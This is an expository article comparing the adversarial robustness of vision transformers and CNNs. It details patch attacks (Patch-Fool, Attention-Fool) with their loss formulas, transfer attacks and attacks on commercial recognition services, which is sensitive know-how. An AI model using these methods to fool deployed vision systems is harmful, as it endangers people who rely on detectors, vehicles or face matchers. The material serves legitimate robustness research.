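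A second model whose slopes are half as steep ends at 77% with the small bound and about 8% with the large one. It looks clearly better in the first test, but in the second it almost certainly gives a wrong answer too. The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate over longer distances, though PGD partly compensates by recalculating the slopes at every step.

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images but does not directly limit how steeply the loss changes around them, so undefended models of both kinds fail as larger pixel changes are allowed. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 with matched training fell from 22.3% at the smallest limits on pixel changes to 0.06% at the middle ones and zero at the largest. Once two models both reach zero, the test cannot show which is more robust.

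Adversarial training affects robustness far more than the choice of architecture does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, with 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 60.1% under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 4/255. In February 2025, the top 24 ImageNet models for this bound on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, included both ConvNeXt models and Swin transformers.

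### Images that no attacker has changed

Bai and colleagues found a clearer advantage for transformers on shifted data, meaning images that differ from the training set but contain no computed perturbation. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, DeiT-S classified 12.2% of images correctly, against 3.2% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage, DeiT-S had an error score of 48.0, against 57.9 for ResNet-50. The best training recipe they found for ResNet-50 raised its ImageNet-A accuracy to 6.3% and lowered its ImageNet-C error score to 52.3. They credited the remaining gaps to the transformer's architecture.

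Tang and colleagues found the opposite, with CNNs more robust to most natural noise. The training recipe seems to explain much of the difference. On their scale for ImageNet-C, where higher is better, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4 when both were trained with the same recipe. ViT-B/16 scored 41.5 with the recipe designed for ViTs.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, then questioned whether attention was responsible, although two of them had worked on the earlier study. They changed ResNets in three ways, while keeping DeiT's training recipe and a similar amount of computation:

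- The first layer cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as in a ViT.
- Later filters cover up to 11 by 11 positions instead of 3 by 3.
- Each block has fewer activation and normalisation layers.

One of the resulting CNNs had an ImageNet-C error of 40.9, against 42.8 for DeiT-S. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of objects but keeps their shape, it classified 20.2% of images correctly, against 16.2% for DeiT-S. In another of the ResNets, patches alone raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, while clean accuracy fell by about a point. Attention is therefore not necessary for good results on shifted data. Wang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their results do not show whether such CNNs would also withstand small perturbations.

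Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected that Bai and colleagues' matched training put the transformer at a disadvantage. Cutting DeiT's schedule from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its augmentation made it perform well below its best, so the result is of limited use to someone choosing a model. They compared strong published models trained with their usual recipes and found no clear winner. On ImageNet-A, for example, ConvNeXt-XL scored 61.1%, Swin-L 59.5% and ViT-L/16 47.1%. These tests, too, covered shifted data and the reliability of the models' confidence but included no norm-bounded attack.

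Pinto and colleagues also showed that such rankings are fragile. ImageNet-A consists of images selected because ResNets got them wrong, which puts any ResNet at a disadvantage. When they changed only how they resized and cropped the test images, a ResNet-50 variant's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0% to 26.9%, overtaking ViT-B/16.

### More data and newer models

Recent models learn from far more images than ImageNet contains. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and made visible changes, such as shifted colours, geometric masks, inserted objects and image damage. The average attack success rate, in per cent, fell with the number of training images:

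$$\text{ASR}=-3.16\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}})+55.53$$

Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate (ASR). But larger models are usually trained on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and ten times the model size for a drop of 12.5. Going from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to the 142 million used for DINOv2, a family of ViTs that learn without labels, would lower the ASR by about 6.5 points on the first estimate and about one point on the second.

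The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates. The study attributes DINOv2's advantage to its carefully selected training images.

These results do not apply to small perturbations, because the study used no gradient-based or norm-bounded attacks. Earlier experiments suggest that extra training data helps less against small perturbations. Tang and colleagues found that pretraining ViT-B/16 on the larger ImageNet-21K raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 3.8% to 23.1% but lowered its worst-case robustness to attacks. Kim and colleagues found that a larger dataset made ViT-B more robust to strong distortions but less robust to very faint ones.

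Model size may not help in the same way either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three DINOv2 models, each with a defence, on spotting faulty products after seeing four normal examples. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the smallest model did best. It is also known to do well at this task without an attack, so the result is only weak evidence about image classification.

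Newer systems that combine vision with language remain vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that untargeted PGD attacks on the image lowered the accuracy of both models it tested. One of them, Llama 3.2 Vision, lost accuracy quickly under small perturbations, but the loss levelled off at around ten percentage points as the perturbations grew. Models with higher accuracy on standard benchmarks were not reliably more robust.

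## Why can one small adversarial patch mislead a whole vision transformer?

An adversarial patch the size of one image patch covers only 0.5% of a 224×224-pixel image, but it gives the attacker complete control over one token. Every other token can draw on that token from the first layer onwards, and the softmax can give it almost all of the attention, which is how one patch can mislead the whole model. Several studies from 2021 and 2022 found plain ViTs more vulnerable to such patches than CNNs. However, a stronger attack, also from 2022, defeated a CNN on nearly every image too, so CNNs are not necessarily safer.

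### From an equal share to 99%

Leave the class token aside, and suppose that a token's query gives all 196 image tokens the same score. Each then receives 1/196 of the attention, about 0.5%. If the attacker raises one of the scores by *s*, that token's share becomes

$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+195}$$

For *s* = 5, the exponential is about 148 and the share is 43%. For *s* = 10, it is about 22,026 and the share is 99%. The attention step then outputs almost a copy of the patch's value vector, and the other 195 tokens together contribute 1%.

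Each head in ViT-Base uses query and key vectors with 768/12 = 64 dimensions and divides their dot products by √64 = 8, so raising an attention score by 5 means raising the dot product by 40. One change to a key can do this for many queries only if those queries point in roughly the same direction; otherwise it would raise some scores and lower others. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted queries and keys from trained models and found heads where the two formed separate clusters. In such a head, moving a single key towards the query cluster raises its score with nearly all queries.

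They also simulated the effect with random tokens, letting the attacker change one of them. The attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave that token 99% or more of their attention. It needed smaller changes to the token when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the tokens' average was further from zero. Trained ViTs tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-Base, the combined query and key matrices can multiply a vector's length by up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

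Ordinary damage to an image patch does not attract a vision transformer's attention. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same recipe and applied noise, blur and similar corruption to 32 of the 196 image patches. DeiT-S misclassified 1.8% of the images and ResNet-50 3.7%, and the transformer paid less attention to the damaged patches. The transformer was more vulnerable than ResNet-50 to a single adversarial patch, which fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%.

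The patch often captured only part of the model's attention. In DeiT-S, it accounted for about 2% of the total gradient over the image, four times its share of the area. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the patch in only 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50. Gradients measure attention only indirectly, but these results suggest that a patch can cause an error with far less than 99% of the attention.

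Two further results from the same study suggest that attention is the cause. MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts images into the same patches but has no attention, was about as robust as a ResNet, with a fooling rate of 31.4%. Dividing all attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax spreads attention more evenly, and this made DeiT more robust. In the example above, a constant of 2 reduces the lead in score from 5 to 2.5 and the share of attention from 43% to 6%.

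### Patch-Fool

Fu and colleagues built their attack, Patch-Fool, around attention. It first runs the model on the clean image and adds up the attention that each token *j* receives from all tokens *i* in all heads *h* of a layer *l*:

$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i}a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

The attack picks the image patch with the highest total in the fifth layer. In later layers each token already mixes information from much of the image, so it is a poorer guide to which input patch matters. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the chosen patch *p* to maximise

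$$J=J_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is the attention that the patch receives in all layers, weighted by α = 0.002. The two goals can conflict, because a change that attracts more attention may also make the correct label more likely. When that happens, Patch-Fool removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient. Without this correction, adding the two terms left DeiT-B, a larger model, with 63.5% accuracy. The cross-entropy loss alone reduced accuracy to 22.1%, and the corrected combination reduced it to 19.0%.

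On 2,500 ImageNet images, large changes to a single image patch left DeiT-S 16.31 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50. With the same two published models, DeiT-S was 18.70 points more accurate under a weak PGD attack, which made tiny changes across the whole image (with a bound of 0.001).

Most of the damage to the transformer came from Patch-Fool's free control over every pixel of one token, and the parts of the attack that use attention contributed little. With a randomly chosen patch and only the cross-entropy loss, DeiT-S's accuracy was already down to 7.4%, and choosing the patch by attention lowered it to 6.3%. The choice of patch mattered more for ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 31.6% with a random patch to 24.0% with the patch that had the largest gradients.

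Fu and colleagues confirmed that concentration matters by comparing attacks that changed 0.5% of an image's pixels. When all the changed pixels had to lie in one image patch, accuracy was 7.9% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. When they could lie anywhere, it was 3.6% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for ResNet-50. The strength of the change also matters. When the attack was confined to one patch and could change each colour value by at most 8/255, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 (66.8% against 51.2%), but at a limit of 128/255 it was less accurate (14.5% against 24.6%).

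Studies disagree on whether faint changes inside a patch fool the small transformer DeiT-Ti more easily than ResNet-18. Gu, Tresp and Qin fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. With a similar limit on the size of the changes, Fu and colleagues found DeiT-Ti more robust than ResNet-18. The results may differ because Gu, Tresp and Qin trained their models identically, while Fu and colleagues used published ones.

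### Attention-Fool and the scores before the softmax

Patch-Fool is designed to raise attention weights after the softmax, where gradients give an attacker little guidance. A pixel change can affect the output of an attention step through the values or through the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in the early layers of ViTs, the part of the gradient that passes through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. PGD with an ordinary loss therefore works mostly through the values, almost as if the attention weights were fixed.

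The slope of the softmax shows why. When one score rises, the token's own share *a* changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{ds}=a(1-a)$$

At an equal share of 0.5%, this rate is about 0.005, so raising the score by 0.1 only moves the share from 0.51% to 0.56%. The rate is also tiny near a share of 99%, and is large only between these two extremes. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore gains almost nothing from the first small steps, even though a lead of 10 in the score would capture nearly the whole share.

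Attention-Fool, the attack that Lovisotto and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by working on the scores themselves. For one head and one layer, it maximises the average score that all *n* queries give to the key of the attacked token, *i\**:

$$L_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt d}$$

The gradient of this expression with respect to the key is the average query divided by √*d*. It points towards the centre of the query cluster and does not shrink when the token's share of attention is close to 0 or 1. The attack rescales queries and keys so that heads are comparable, then combines all heads and layers, giving more weight to those with the highest scores. Without rescaling, the added term made the attack far weaker than the ordinary loss alone. A variant raises only the score from the class token, which the classifier reads.

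Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner, using 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Ordinary loss | With scores from all tokens | With score from class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
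| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 80.6 | 49.0 | – | – |

The new loss helps most against ViT-B with 384-pixel images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the picture. Against DeiT-B, it helps little or weakens the attack. The clustering account does not predict this, because DeiT-B's query and key matrices stretch vectors more than ViT-B's in all six layers the paper lists. With the same optimiser and patch position, Patch-Fool's loss left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than the ordinary loss. That supports the argument against targeting the attention weights after the softmax, though the comparison left out Patch-Fool's own method of choosing the patch.

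Capturing attention also gives the attacker little extra control over which wrong answer the model gives. In a targeted test, the attack using the ordinary loss made ViT-B assign 42.7% of images to the attacker's chosen class, compared with 43.6% for the class-token variant. An attacker without gradients did much worse on the untargeted task, where a random search for patch contents left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy.

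### One corner patch against a detector

The clearest evidence that a single token can mislead a model comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds a CNN's output into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner of 100 photographs and optimised it to make DETR label objects as background. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score up to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them, and ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch.

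For DETR with a ResNet-101, an ordinary patch lowered the mAP from 54.4 to 31.8. Adding the attention loss for a single token in the first encoder layer lowered it to 2.1, so the detector missed nearly all objects, including those far from the patch. The version with a ResNet-50 kept a higher mAP of 21.0.

The researchers then restored only that token to its clean value, and the mAP of the ResNet-101 version recovered to 48.9. The same repair hardly helped against the ordinary patch, leaving the mAP at about 33. The attention loss had therefore concentrated nearly all its effect in one of at least 625 tokens, while the ordinary patch worked through several.

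In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) confirmed that attacking attention scores before the softmax works better than attacking the weights after it, but they used a faint perturbation of the whole image (8/255) instead of a patch. Their attack tried to make all of an object's attention scores equal. It reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 0.97 when it targeted the scores, and to 7.96 when it targeted the weights. Detection can therefore collapse when attention scatters, even if no token captures it. The perturbation also alters the CNN features that the transformer receives, so the experiment does not show that attention is the only cause.

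One token can dominate a vision transformer's attention only if every token can attend to every other. Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few locations that the model selects. No single key is shared by all queries, so one token cannot dominate. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks on ordinary ViTs do not transfer to these models. The paper instead uses two patches, one of which shifts the selected locations towards the other, which contains the adversarial pattern.

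Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* that drawing attention from the entire image is wasteful when attacking detectors with ordinary attention. Their patch instead draws attention from the regions that contain objects, and also interferes with the decoder's attention to the image.

*DRIFT* (2026) measured attention capture in π₀, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the patch received 28 to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the image, averaged over layers and heads. Without the patch, the same region received 1.7%. A share as large as the patch's would result if each of the roughly nine tokens under it had an attention score about 2.5 higher than the rest.

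### Alignment with the token grid

Most of these attacks on classifiers line up the adversarial patch exactly with one cell of the model's grid. Gu, Tresp and Qin found that shifting a finished patch by one pixel reduced the fooling rate on DeiT-S to about 0.3%, even though the patch still covered 94% of its original cell. The linear embedding multiplies every pixel by a weight specific to its place in the cell, so the shift gives nearly every pixel the wrong weight. A shift of exactly 16 pixels, onto the neighbouring cell, left a fooling rate of about 8%. For DeiT-Ti, the rates were about 2.5% after one pixel and 29% after 16.

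Alignment matters much less if the attacker optimises the patch for a fixed position. With patches at random positions, the fooling rate on DeiT-S fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. Size has a larger effect. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of a cell's area, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 50.1%. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde likewise found that ViTs were about as robust as ResNets to patches smaller than a token, but less robust to patches the size of a token.

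A printed patch will rarely line up with the grid that a vision transformer uses to divide an image, so *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes patches designed to work even when misaligned.

### When the attacker can search for the best position

Transformers do not do worse than CNNs in every comparison. Bai and colleagues found no clear difference between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under an attack that pastes textured patches, when both models were trained with strong augmentation. Even for attacks aligned with the grid, the gap depends on the CNN. In tests by Joshi and colleagues on 300 images, a DeiT model kept 17.3% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-101.

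*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) went further by letting the attacker search for the best patch position on each image. The attack tries all 196 grid cells and another 169 positions centred on the corners where four cells meet, where the patch covers a quarter of each cell. It runs 20 optimisation steps at every position, keeps the most promising fifth of the positions, and runs 480 more steps at each of those. The loss is the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, with no attention term.

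The table compares percentage accuracy under a single 16 by 16 patch in three studies. The figures for Gu, Tresp and Qin cover only images that both models classify correctly without a patch.

| Study | Position of the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu, Tresp and Qin | One specified grid cell | 38.5 | 69.4 |
| Fu and colleagues, ordinary loss | Most attended cell for DeiT-S, largest gradients for ResNet-50 | 6.3 | 24.0 |
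| Croce and Hein | Best of 365 positions | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The gap shrinks from 31 points to 18 and then to 1 as the attacker gains more freedom over the patch's position. The studies also differ in optimiser and images, but a CNN should lose more when the attacker can search for the best position, because its robustness depends more on where the patch is. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's hardly changed. Gu, Tresp and Qin saw the same pattern even on images whose main object was in a corner, so centred subjects don't fully explain it.

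Croce and Hein's patches reduced DeiT-S to 0% accuracy whether they spanned four tokens or aligned with one. Against XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, the patches spanning four tokens were slightly more effective, leaving 4.9% accuracy instead of 6.7%. A patch therefore doesn't need to cover exactly one token. An attention loss isn't necessary either. With the patch fixed in the top left corner, Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-B to 0% without one, where Attention-Fool had left 13.1%. Some of the robustness measured with earlier attacks, in the CNN as well as the transformers, was due to weak optimisation of the patches.

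### Creased patches on images of people

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, studied a much larger patch, meant to resemble a pattern on clothing. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to tell images of people from other images, using crops around objects in the COCO photo collection. During optimisation, software rotated, resized and relit the patch and added fabric-like creases. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of people whom the model labelled "non-person", ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%.

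| Original model | ASR |
|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21k version | 40.04% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k version | 66.40% |
| DINO | 99.97% |

The patches covered 30 to 60% of the image, roughly 60 to 120 times the area of one ViT image patch. On a close crop, a patch that large can hide much of the person. Cools and colleagues did not test random or plain patches of the same size, so it is unclear how many errors came from the optimised pattern and how many from covering the person. The attack success rate also counts people the model would have missed without a patch. This may inflate the figure for DINOv3, which found only 68.6% of people in the clean test after fine-tuning, although the paper reports 94.2% clean accuracy for it in the patch experiment.

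The team tested the patches only digitally, not in print. What the paper calls transfer from CNNs to ViTs is mainly the reuse of a method that other researchers had developed for CNN-based person detectors. The team optimised a separate patch for each of the four models, over 3,024 to 5,328 steps, so the success rates apply to an attacker with access to the target model. Only one illustrated example uses a patch made for one ViT on another, and it lowered the probability of "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

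*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who sees only a detector's scores. The patches strongly suppressed detections by two CNN-based detectors and substantially suppressed those of YOLOS, a transformer. In a small physical test with printed and photographed patches, they repeatedly caused errors from different viewpoints and on different objects.

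## Do adversarial images made on one kind of network fool the other?

Adversarial images made on one kind of network often fool the other, but less reliably than they fool another network of the same kind. Images made on a ViT tend to fool CNNs more often than images made on a CNN fool ViTs. The success rate depends heavily on the size of the perturbation and on how the attacker's model was trained.

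An attacker who can neither see the target's weights nor query it has to rely on a transfer attack, which uses images made on a substitute model. The more often these images fool the target, the less a manufacturer can protect a system by keeping its weights secret or choosing an unusual architecture.

Transfer depends on how far the two models' gradients agree, as earlier studies cited by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found. Suppose the attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the substitute's loss. The target's loss then changes by roughly

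$$\Delta L_{\text{target}}\approx\varepsilon\sum_i \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{sub}}}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial x_i}$$

In the earlier example with a bound of 4/255, a white-box attack raised the loss by about 4.7. If the two networks' gradients have the same sign at only 55% of the colour values, and all slopes are equally steep, the changes at the other 45% cancel all but a tenth of the effect. The loss then rises by 0.47, and the probability of the correct label falls from 90% to 56%. With a bound of 16/255, which most transfer studies use, the same 55% agreement lowers that probability to about 14%.

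### Low transfer between model families

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared ViTs with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are large CNNs pretrained on extra data. Every model had a robust accuracy of 0% under the two strongest of six white-box attacks.

To test transfer, the researchers took 1,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum on the first model, and recorded the highest share of images that fooled the second across the three attacks. The table gives some of the ImageNet results, in per cent, with a perturbation bound of about 16/255.

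| Substitute | Target: ViT-L/16 | Target: BiT-R152x4 | Target: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 27.4 | 40.1 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 8.4 | 24.9 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 86.7 |

Attention alone cannot explain this pattern. BiT models and ResNets are both CNNs, yet images made on one rarely fooled the other in these pairs. Images made on ViT-B/16 fooled a version of ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel inputs 39.6% of the time, slightly less often than they fooled ResNet-50 (44.0%).

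The rates also depend on the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used plain PGD at 16/255 and counted only images that had fooled the network they were made on. Of those made on ResNet-50, 2.3% also fooled ViT-B/16, and 10.2% of those made on ViT-B/16 also fooled ResNet-50. When the attack randomly resized and padded the image at each step, the rates rose to 7.1% and 36.7%.

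*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also reports that adversarial images made on Inception-v3, a CNN, fool ViT-B/16 much less often than images made on ViT-B/16 fool Inception-v3. One possible reason is that perturbations made on a CNN exploit fine detail, which ViTs depend on less.

### A ViT and a CNN in one ensemble

Because transfer is low, one simple defence is to run a ViT and a CNN together and pick one at random to classify each image. Mahmood and colleagues paired the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 with BiT-R152x4. An attack on the ViT alone fooled it every time but fooled the CNN on only 26.3% of images, so the expected success rate against the pair is (100 + 26.3)/2 ≈ 63%.

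That calculation assumes that the attacker ignores the CNN. Someone who knows both sets of weights can look for one perturbation that fools both models. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which the researchers built for this purpose, adds the two gradients:

$$G=\alpha_C\frac{\partial L_{\text{CNN}}}{\partial x}+\alpha_V\,\phi\odot\frac{\partial L_{\text{ViT}}}{\partial x}$$

The attacker chooses the weights α to balance the models. The map φ combines the attention from all the ViT's layers with the image itself, and ⊙ means value-by-value multiplication, so regions that the ViT attends to count for more. Each step moves the image in the direction of the sign of *G*. SAGA succeeded against the ensemble on 91.8% of ImageNet images and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images.

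The ensemble did much better against attackers without the weights. One such attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training images and used the ensemble's labels for them to train a substitute ViT. The ensemble correctly classified 57% of the attacked images, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model. Against an attack that refined each image over up to 10,000 queries, the ensemble's accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet.

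Part of the gain against query-based attacks may come from the random choice rather than from the mix of architectures, since inconsistent answers make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a change helped. But the random choice is weak against repeated submissions, because an image that reliably fools the ViT has an 87.5% chance of reaching it at least once in three tries.

### Making perturbations less specific to the substitute

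An attack that follows one model's gradient for many steps also exploits weaknesses specific to that model, which researchers call overfitting to the substitute. Early attempts to reduce this overfitting on ViTs borrowed methods designed for CNNs and gave poor results, according to *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025). Later methods change how the attack uses the transformer's parts.

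An ordinary attack raises the loss of one classifier at the end of the network, so the perturbation can overfit to the final layer. Naseer and colleagues addressed this by adding a module that refines the features after each transformer layer and passes them to a shared classifier, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. This turns one ViT into an ensemble of shallower and deeper networks. A perturbation that fools all of them has to disturb features at every depth and cannot depend on a peculiarity of the final layer.

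Wei and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting to the substitute model's attention pattern. Their attack computes attention normally but blocks the gradient through the attention weights, so the attacker changes the image as if those weights were fixed. It also updates only a random selection of image patches at each step, which keeps the perturbation from depending on a particular combination of patches. In Attention-Fool, by contrast, the attacker has the target's own weights and benefits from exploiting its exact attention pattern.

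A few tokens can also have far larger gradients than the rest and dominate the perturbation, even if they matter only to the substitute model. Zhang and colleagues remove these extreme gradients from the attention weights, the queries, keys and values, and the small network in each layer. A later method, gradient normalisation scaling, rescales gradients instead.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, change the model's forward calculation as well. They first noticed that switching off a few attention blocks in the substitute improved transfer, which suggested that some attention maps were redundant and encouraged overfitting. Their method keeps these maps but varies them at random:

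$$A'=\text{softmax}(A\odot M)$$

Here *A* is a map of attention weights, and *M* contains random multipliers, between −24 and 26 for ViT-B. The attacker therefore faces a slightly different model at each step, and these models stand in for the unknown target. The second part of the method blends each token with its values from previous steps, so the attack depends less on errors in any one step. With ViT-B as the substitute and a bound of 16/255, the attack fooled 12 other models on an average of 84.3% of images. The momentum attack it builds on reached 50.9%, and Zhang and colleagues' method reached 76.9%.

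*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) weakens the gradients of tokens with short vectors, on the assumption that these tokens contain background or details that only the substitute model uses. It also blurs the attacked image slightly at every step to discourage fine patterns that suit only one model. The blur reduced the high-frequency share of the perturbation's energy from about 52–55% to 45–47%.

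Adversarial images that TESSER made on ViT-B/16, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, fooled four ordinarily trained CNNs 58.8% of the time on average, compared with 49.8% for the best earlier method in the test. Against seven other transformers, the averages were 80.8% and 77.4%. The paper reports 83.2% for TESSER on transformers, but that average includes ViT-B/16 itself, which the attack fooled every time.

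These gains can shrink when someone else runs the comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested the methods under common settings, again at 16/255. Averaged over the seven undefended models other than the ViT, Ren and colleagues' method reached 69.3% and Zhang and colleagues' 68.8%, a gap of half a point compared with more than seven in the original paper. Naseer and colleagues' method averaged 62.3% and Wei and colleagues' 58.8%. The best ViT method in the benchmark, LL2S, reached 85.0% by exploiting several kinds of redundancy inside the transformer at once.

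### The same attack in every direction

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used the same attack in every direction of transfer, on 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation bound of 16/255. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages the gradient over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the target's accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean better transfer. All the targets had ordinary training, and the last two columns compare two versions of each substitute.

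| Direction | Substitute → target | Clean | Ordinary substitute | Adversarially trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT to ViT | ViT-Ti/16 → ViT-B/16 | 83.80 | 33.90 | 39.45 |
| ViT to CNN | ViT-Ti/16 → ResNet152 | 72.80 | 34.60 | 22.65 |
| ViT to CNN | ViT-Ti/16 → EfficientNetV2-L | 84.35 | 59.40 | 58.15 |
| CNN to ViT | DenseNet121 → ViT-B/16 | 83.80 | 53.05 | 34.60 |
| CNN to ViT | EfficientNet-B0 → ViT-B/16 | 83.80 | 43.85 | 29.65 |
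| CNN to CNN | DenseNet121 → ResNet152 | 72.80 | 17.30 | 11.35 |

With ordinary substitutes, the attack from the small ViT lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 50 points, more than the attack from either CNN did. The target model mattered as much as the direction of transfer. The same ViT images lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 38 points and EfficientNetV2-L's by only 25. The study used only one ViT as a substitute, and it was very small, so a larger ViT might give different results.

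When the substitute was adversarially trained, the order reversed for ViT-B/16, and images made on either CNN in the table were more damaging than those made on the small ViT. Awad and colleagues attribute this to adversarially trained models using features that other networks are more likely to share. In their examples, such a model relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, whereas an ordinary model relied more on feather texture and background.

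Adversarially trained substitutes had the greatest advantage over ordinary ones when the target was adversarially trained too. Images made on ordinary substitutes reduced the average accuracy of these targets to 48.09%, while images made on adversarially trained substitutes reduced it to 13.16%. A company that publishes a robust model may therefore also give attackers a good substitute for other robust models.

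### The limits of low transfer as protection

How much protection low transfer offers depends largely on the perturbation bound. The strongest attack Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 65.0% of images at a bound of 16/255 but only 8.2% at 4/255. For attacks aimed at one particular wrong label, the rates were 10.6% and zero. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the same attack reached 90.6% on a ViT at 16/255. The 65.0% figure counts only images that every model classified correctly beforehand, which probably explains part of the difference.

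Adversarial images can fail to fool a network with the same architecture and still fool one with a different architecture. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, 0.4% of plain PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and 5.6% of those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one. At 16/255, plain PGD images made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled an ordinary ViT-B 71.4% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 79.0% of the time.

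A product based on a public ViT may be easier to attack because anyone can make adversarial images on a closely related model. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that images made on one ViT fooled other ViTs 91.1 to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72 to 82.4% between CNNs.

Keeping a model secret has not reliably protected commercial services. Ren and colleagues made adversarial images on a substitute model and submitted them to two online image recognition services. The images fooled Baidu's service 86% of the time and Aliyun's 80%. They used only 50 images, so each rate has a margin of error of about ten points. Whether such images would fool a commercial vehicle or a face matcher also depends on the camera and the rest of the system.

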